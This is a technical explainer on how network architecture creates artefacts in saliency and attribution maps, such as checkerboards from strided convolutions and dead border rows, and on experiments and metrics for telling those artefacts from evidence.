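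Arya and colleagues did score them in their chest X-ray study. They removed the grids from B-cos networks by replacing the stride-2 convolutions with either BlurPool, which is Zhang's blur, or ASAP, which takes the Fourier transform of the feature map and cuts off the frequencies that the smaller map can't represent. The boxes in the table mark areas of pneumonia.

| Network and measure | Original B-cos | BlurPool | ASAP |
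|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, overlap with boxes | 4.7% | 10.6% | 9.6% |
| ResNet-50, share of positive contributions inside boxes | 24.1% | 20.1% | 21.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, overlap with boxes | 1.4% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| ConvNeXt-base, share of positive contributions inside boxes | 18.6% | 20.1% | 21.9% |

In ResNet-50 the overlap doubled while the share of positive contributions inside the boxes fell. The overlap measure can explain this, because it compared the boxes only with pixels brighter than half the map's maximum. If a grid makes one pixel in four more than twice as bright as its neighbours, only a quarter of the pixels pass this threshold, even when the map lies exactly within the box. Removing the grid fills in the missing pixels without locating the disease any better. Grad-CAM shows the same effect on the unmodified B-cos ResNet-50, where its coarse blobs reached an overlap of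 17.3% though only 17.6% of their total lay inside the boxes. For ConvNeXt both measures improved, which is better evidence that the maps became more accurate as well as more even.

Another pixel-level method, gradient × input, hardly benefited. On the B-cos ResNet-50, its overlap was 0.7% before the change, 0.9% with BlurPool and 0.8% with ASAP, so the strided layers are evidently not the main reason those maps don't fill the boxes. The new layers also slightly lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a B-cos ResNet-50, from 72.2% to 71.3% with BlurPool and 70.7% with ASAP, in one training run of each.

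*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) adds smoothing to a network without changing how it downsamples. A block placed after the first residual block blurs the feature maps, mixes the channels and adds the result to the unblurred maps. The network is also trained adversarially, which means it learns from images altered to mislead it. On ImageNette, a ten-category subset of ImageNet, adding the block to adversarial training made gradient maps slightly more stable relative to the output (2.77 against 2.88, where lower is better) but reduced accuracy from 70.8% to 66.6%. Participants in a 65-person study found the smoothed maps more sufficient and trustworthy.

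The block is unlikely to remove a checkerboard, because its unblurred branch passes the pattern from later layers back to the image. The participants' ratings aren't evidence that the maps are accurate, since people can prefer a smooth map without knowing what the network used.

Kernel padding also changes the strided layers and requires retraining, while spatially balanced pooling and 225-pixel images mainly address the weak edges.

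### Whether smoothing makes a map less faithful

If a network relies more on some phases than on others, an even map hides that difference. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) raises this concern about methods that average over perturbed images, which make explanations clearer but may shift them away from the original model.

Suppose, for example, that a score is a weighted sum of pixels of equal value, with weights that alternate between 1 and 2. The true gradient map ranks the pixels with weight 2 first, so a deletion test that removes pixels in that order lowers the score to a third of its original value by the halfway point. The average score over the whole test is 0.42 of the original. A smoothed map ranks all pixels equally, so the score falls in a straight line and averages 0.5, which is 20% worse. The insertion score would also worsen,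 from 0.58 to 0.5.

The backward hook tests this prediction most cleanly because it changes the map but not the network. Its deletion scores were 16.2% worse, much as predicted, but its insertion scores were 0.8% better instead of worse. Real classifiers need recognisable parts of an object, which scattered pixels don't supply, however large their weights are.

When Muzellec and colleagues replaced the deleted pixels with random noise, FORGrad likewise improved insertion scores for six of the seven gradient methods but worsened deletion scores for five. The plain gradient's insertion score improved from 0.27 to 0.37, while its deletion score worsened from 0.08 to 0.09. The rise in faithfulness therefore came almost entirely from insertion.

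Herdt and colleagues suggest that the original network may rely on fewer pixels because its strided convolutions make some count more than others, while the surrogate uses them more evenly. That could explain the surrogate's worse deletion scores without any fault in its maps. The same explanation doesn't work for the backward hook, because the network still relies on the pixels that count more, but the map no longer shows which ones they are. The deletion test is also imperfect, because removing scattered pixels creates an unnatural texture, which alone may give scattered maps better scores.

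The main evidence on the other side is Muzellec and colleagues' finding that a filtered gradient predicts changes in the output almost as well as the full one. Its weight depends on the changes ε they made to the image, and the paper mentions "different values of ε" without specifying their form. The results offer some clues. If ε were independent noise at every pixel, the expected squared error from filtering would be

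(variance of the noise) × (sum of squares of the removed part of the gradient)

so every removed frequency would count equally. The strongest filter kept only about 25 of the 50,176 frequencies but still predicted much better than a gradient of zeros. With independent noise, that would require these few frequencies to hold a large share of the gradient's energy, which is hard to reconcile with such noisy maps. Nor was ε likely to be the same at every pixel. In that case only the sum of the gradient would matter, and shuffling the gradient preserves its sum, yet the shuffled gradient predicted poorly. The changes were therefore probably smooth but not uniform.

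If so, the two sets of results are compatible. A smoothed gradient predicts what happens when a whole region becomes a little brighter or darker, but it is worse at identifying the individual pixels whose removal does the most damage. Claims that the high frequencies are "non-informative", as Muzellec and colleagues put it, hold for predicting the effect of such regional changes but not for finding those pixels. Kim and colleagues were more cautious in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, stressing that the nonzero gradients on their patch of random noise did not mean that all noise in a map is irrelevant.

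A smoothed map is usually better for finding which object or organ influenced a decision, provided its caption gives the filter and its width. Maps used to study attacks that alter single pixels should keep the grid, because it reflects how the network's sensitivity varies from pixel to pixel. Retraining with different layers avoids this conflict by making the sensitivity itself more even, which the exact gradient then shows. But maps from the retrained network can't be used to explain decisions the old one has already made.

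## Telling an artefact from evidence in an attribution map

A network's layer list predicts where architectural patterns will appear in its attribution maps, and a few cheap experiments can check the prediction. Suppose a gradient map has a dark line along the bottom edge and a fine checkerboard everywhere else. The network classifies 97×97 images and has one 3×3 convolution with stride 2 and two 2×2 pools:

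| Layer | Kernel, stride, padding | Output size | Remainder | Real rows missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 3, 2, 1 | 49 | 0 | none |
| Max pool 1 | 2, 2, 0 | 24 | 1 | the 49th |
| Convolution 2 | 3, 1, 1 | 24 | 0 | none |
| Max pool 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 12 | 0 | none |

An average over the 12×12 cells and a linear layer then produce the scores. The total stride is 8, so away from the borders a fixed pattern must repeat every 8 pixels or more often. With all weights set to 1, the path counts along one axis are:

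```
pixel         1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  ...  89 90 91 92 93 94 95 96 97
path count    2  4  2  5  3  6  3  6  ...   3  6  3  5  2  4  2  2  0
```

In the interior, even-numbered rows have twice as many paths as odd-numbered ones, because the strided convolution covers them twice. Row 97 has no paths because it feeds only the 49th output of that convolution, which the pool skips. The dark line should therefore be exactly zero and one pixel thick, with a matching line on the right. If it isn't zero, the layer list is wrong. For example, the pool may round its output size up.

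### Experiments with the image

If the layers cause both patterns, the experiments should come out like this:

| Experiment | Dark line | Checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| Move the photograph up by one row | Stays in row 97 | Bright pixels stay on even rows |
| Average the maps of several hundred photographs | Exactly zero | Remains |
| Average the maps of several images of random noise | Exactly zero | Remains |
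| Replace the weights with random ones | Exactly zero | Remains, probably weaker |
| Remove the last row and column | Disappears, and the scores stay identical | Unchanged |
| Add a row at the bottom and a column on the right | Becomes two pixels wide | Unchanged |

The original and shifted images are best cropped from one larger photograph, so that the shift adds no artificial border. The sum of the absolute gradients on even rows, divided by the sum on odd rows, measures the pattern. If this ratio is 2 both before and after a one-row shift, the pattern is tied to the pixel grid. If a striped fabric in the photograph caused it, the ratio would fall to about one half. A two-row shift can't distinguish these cases, because even rows stay even.

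A grid from max pooling can also stay in place when the image moves, if the feature map's values increase steadily toward one side. In this network, such a grid would repeat every 4 or 8 pixels, which distinguishes it from the convolution's grid. When the two periods are the same, mirroring the photograph distinguishes the grids, because it moves the max-pooling spikes to the other column of each window but leaves the strided convolution's pattern in place.

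Averaging over photographs also separates the two. By path counts, the checkerboard's standard deviation is 48% of its mean. The unevenness left by max pooling is about 17% after 100 images and would be 9% after 400. Trained weights partly cancel, which could halve the checkerboard's strength, so several hundred images are safer than one hundred. Kim and colleagues recommend a batch size of 1 so that the software can drop the negative values from each image's gradient before adding it to the total.

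Averaged maps are less reliable for identifying broad artefacts, because photographs tend to have similar compositions. Alsallakh and colleagues show that the mean ImageNet image differs in brightness between top and bottom. A gradual change from top to bottom in an averaged map may therefore come from the photographs, but alternation between adjacent rows almost certainly doesn't.

Alsallakh and colleagues used both random and uniform images to expose patterns in feature maps. Random images work better for gradient maps of a network with max pooling, because a uniform image causes ties in most pooling windows, and these ties can create a grid that rarely appears with photographs.

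The most decisive experiment for a dark edge is to change the image size by cropping or padding, because rescaling would move every object by a fraction of a pixel. The change should be made at the bottom and right, since a new row at the top would also shift the photograph. If the network accepts only one size, an experimenter can repaint the last row and column instead. If no score changes, the network doesn't use them.

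*Grid2Matrix* (2026) applies similar reasoning to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It varied the number of cells in images of grids and found that the vision encoders' blind spots stayed in exactly the same positions, so it concludes that the encoders probably cause them. It measured what information the encoders retain, not attribution maps.

### Randomising the weights

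In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues introduced weight randomisation as a test of attribution methods. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, either cumulatively from the output towards the image or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they compared maps from a network trained on correct labels with maps from one trained on shuffled labels. If a method's maps barely change, they can't explain what the network has learned.

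*Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) reports that only two of the tested methods fully passed. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM among those whose maps did not depend on the weights. For some methods, maps that looked much the same differed on a similarity metric.

One reason for the failures is that even a random convolution can outline objects. Adebayo and colleagues observed this in a network with a single random convolution and a sum over its outputs. With a ReLU after the convolution, the gradient at pixel j is

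∂S/∂xⱼ = Σ wⱼ₋ᵢ, summed over the outputs i that are positive

In a flat area, neighbouring outputs are either all positive or all blocked, so the gradient is the same at every pixel. Next to an edge, some outputs are positive and others are blocked, so the gradient changes. The map therefore traces the edges in the photograph even though the network has learned nothing.

A pattern that survives randomisation of the weights therefore doesn't require training, but it may still depend on the image. The shift and averaging experiments show whether it is fixed to the pixel grid. In the 97-pixel network, independent random weights would reduce the ratio between the strongest and weakest interior pixels from 4:1 to about 2:1. A single set of random weights can also be uneven by chance, so averaging over several sets is worthwhile.

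Conversely, a pattern that disappears in an untrained network may still be an artefact. For example, ResNets trained at 224 pixels develop lopsided kernels only during training, but these kernels affect every photograph in the same way.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome of the randomisation test depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, the edges and the evidence are in the same place, so a trained and a random network may have similar maps even when the method works. Its experiments used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted that object, and their maps differed clearly from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore weaker evidence against a method than it first seemed.

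Muzellec and colleagues also found that removing high frequencies with FORGrad, their gradient filter, didn't change which methods passed the test.

In *ConwayNet*, Cohen and Gilmore (2026) give an example of a gradient map strongly influenced by the architecture. In a small ordinary convolutional network, the gradient was about 12 times as strong on a handwritten digit as on the background before training, but only 3 times as strong afterward. They then replaced pixels with random noise and measured accuracy, a test that needs no gradients. Accuracy fell from 99.0% to 74.4% with noise on the digit, and to 67.0% with noise on an equal number of background pixels, even though the gradient was stronger on the digit.

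The same study includes a fully connected network whose layers also apply a fixed rule borrowed from the Game of Life, a simulation on a grid of cells. Its gradient was about five times as strong on the digit as on the background, but practically all of it came through the fixed rule. When Cohen and Gilmore blocked that route, almost no gradient reached the pixels. Here too, noise on the background did more damage, with accuracy at 79.8% compared with 85.3% for noise on the digit.

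### What an affected map supports

The zero in row 97 is true of the network but is not evidence about what the photograph shows there. A scratch in that row might be what the classifier was trained to find, and the network might detect it if the photograph were shifted up a few rows.

If row 50 is twice as bright as row 51, phase alone could explain the difference. Rows 50 and 52 have the same phase, so a difference between them is more informative. Lists of the most important pixels are especially unreliable because, where the photograph contributes evenly, the top quarter of the pixels would be those in even rows and even columns.

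Comparing larger regions avoids most of this problem. The path counts of single interior pixels range from 9 to 36. Totals over 3×3 blocks range from 144 to 225, and every 8×8 block has a total of 1,296. Blocks wider than the total stride are therefore much safer to compare than pixels. Widths that are exact multiples of the stride are best, as with occluders, and the blocks should lie well away from the borders. Positive and negative gradients can cancel in a total, so a useful final check is to cover each block and compare the changes in the score.

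Outlines in coarse maps need similar caution. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks. In Grad-CAM maps of two transformers, Swin-B and PVT-v2, the 7×7 grid of the last layer was visible as blocks. If an edge in such a map lies on a multiple of 32 pixels, it is more likely to be a cell border than an object's outline.

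Whether to keep a checkerboard or remove it depends on the question. For a small change ε to one pixel, Kim and colleagues approximate the change in the output as

Δy ≈ ε · R

where R is the network's average sensitivity at that position. To find out whether one faulty sensor pixel could change a prediction, we need R with its checkerboard, because the unequal sensitivity is real. Kim and colleagues suggest that attackers who alter a single pixel could exploit the stronger positions, though they did not test this in the 2021 paper. For questions about whole objects or organs, the alternation is noise to average away.

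Neither reading shows which pixels would be enough for the prediction on their own. As Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Pixels Are Enough?*, a pixel can have a large gradient even if the same information is available elsewhere in the image. Their method searches for a small region that preserves the output when blurred or distorted content replaces everything else. The regions it found for the transformer ViT-S/16 and the convolutional network ConvNeXt-Tiny often differed, although they preserved each network's output about equally well. A difference between two networks' maps therefore does not by itself indicate an artefact.

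### Cell nuclei and wafer defects

In pathology, a conclusion can depend on differences between neighbouring positions in a map. Herdt and colleagues examined a ResNet-18 that detects breast cancer metastases in 224-pixel patches of lymph node tissue. Checkerboard noise made the original network's hidden-layer maps hard to interpret. When they replaced the strided convolutions with their bilinear surrogate, the stage 1 map outlined the cell nuclei and the stage 2 map filled them in. The noise seems to have been particularly strong in this network. Smoothing the backward pass reduced the total variation of its gradient maps by 27.2%, compared with 13.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50. This was the largest reduction among the four networks compared.

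Stage 1 cells are 4 pixels apart, so an alternation between neighbouring cells repeats every 8 pixels. The claim that the network uses the outlines of nuclei rests on differences between neighbouring cells, which a checkerboard can create or hide. The claim that it uses nuclei more than the surrounding tissue is safer because it compares larger areas. Moving the image by 4 pixels, or one cell, tests the first claim by showing whether the outlines in the map move with it. The backward hook offers another check on the original network.

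Coarse maps can also have fixed patterns. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), two convolutional networks classified defects on semiconductor wafers equally well, with a balanced accuracy of about 90%. But each network's Grad-CAM maps showed blobs in much the same places regardless of the wafer, and the two networks' maps rarely highlighted even the same quadrant. The rank correlation between the maps and the defect pixels was 0.04 for one network and 0.02 for the other, both indistinguishable from zero. Attention rollout, which traces a transformer's attention weights through its layers, reached 0.32 on a small transformer.

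The paper attributes the blobs largely to the networks' learned filters. Ordinary upsampling shifts a blob by only half a cell, which is far too little to move it to another quadrant. Averaging the maps over many wafers would expose a pattern that comes from the network, because the average would look much like each single map. Randomising the weights would then show whether the pattern requires training.

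### Scores that favour certain patterns

Artefacts can also affect the metrics that researchers use to compare attribution methods. Muzellec and colleagues tested this with 2,000 random maps that contained no information about the network. Half were low-frequency maps, with a smooth blob at a random position. The other half were high-frequency maps, with the same pixel values scattered over the image.

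| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion | Fidelity (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 | 0.390 |
| Random, high-frequency | 0.138 | 0.179 | 0.041 | 0.310 |
| Random, low-frequency | 0.205 | 0.187 | −0.018 | 0.140 |

The fidelity metric replaces random groups of pixels with a baseline value and correlates the fall in the network's score with each group's total attribution. Scattered random maps reached 79% of the plain gradient's fidelity, more than twice that of the random blobs. A method whose maps contain a checkerboard or other fine noise could therefore have high fidelity for reasons unrelated to its accuracy.

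The deletion score is clearly biased towards scattered maps. Scattered random maps scored 0.138, almost as good as the real gradient's 0.127, while random blobs scored 0.205 (lower is better). This bias may partly explain why smoothing often worsens deletion scores. Muzellec and colleagues see no apparent bias in insertion minus deletion, where the difference between the two kinds of random map is much smaller. Bias can't explain FORGrad's higher score on this combined metric, because FORGrad removes the high frequencies that the metric slightly favours. Anyone who scores a map can run a similar control by shuffling its pixels and scoring the shuffled copy.

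A metric's settings also matter. Nishankar and colleagues used a correlation metric of the same type with 20 random groups of 224 pixels per image. The average score for every method and network fell between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test showed no difference between the methods. With 20 groups, the correlation between two unrelated sets of numbers has a standard deviation of 1/√19, or about 0.23. The scores varied from image to image by about that much (0.22 to 0.25), so they were probably mostly noise. Each group also covered less than half a percent of the image, so altering its pixels was unlikely to change a prediction much.

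Tests of localisation have the opposite weakness, because they can reward coarse maps. For three of the networks, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the box around the object in every image, but the boxes were so large that a random point would have done so in 61% of images. Only 51% to 60% of the total attribution in those networks' maps fell within the object's exact outline, compared with 18% for a random map. Nishankar and colleagues also warn that a 7×7 map can score as more concentrated than a pixel-level map simply because it is coarser.

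Rankings of attribution methods also changed with the architecture. The average rank correlation between the eight networks was 0.35, where 1 means identical rankings. Between ResNet-50 and the transformer EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17. A method that scores well on one network may therefore be a poor choice for another.
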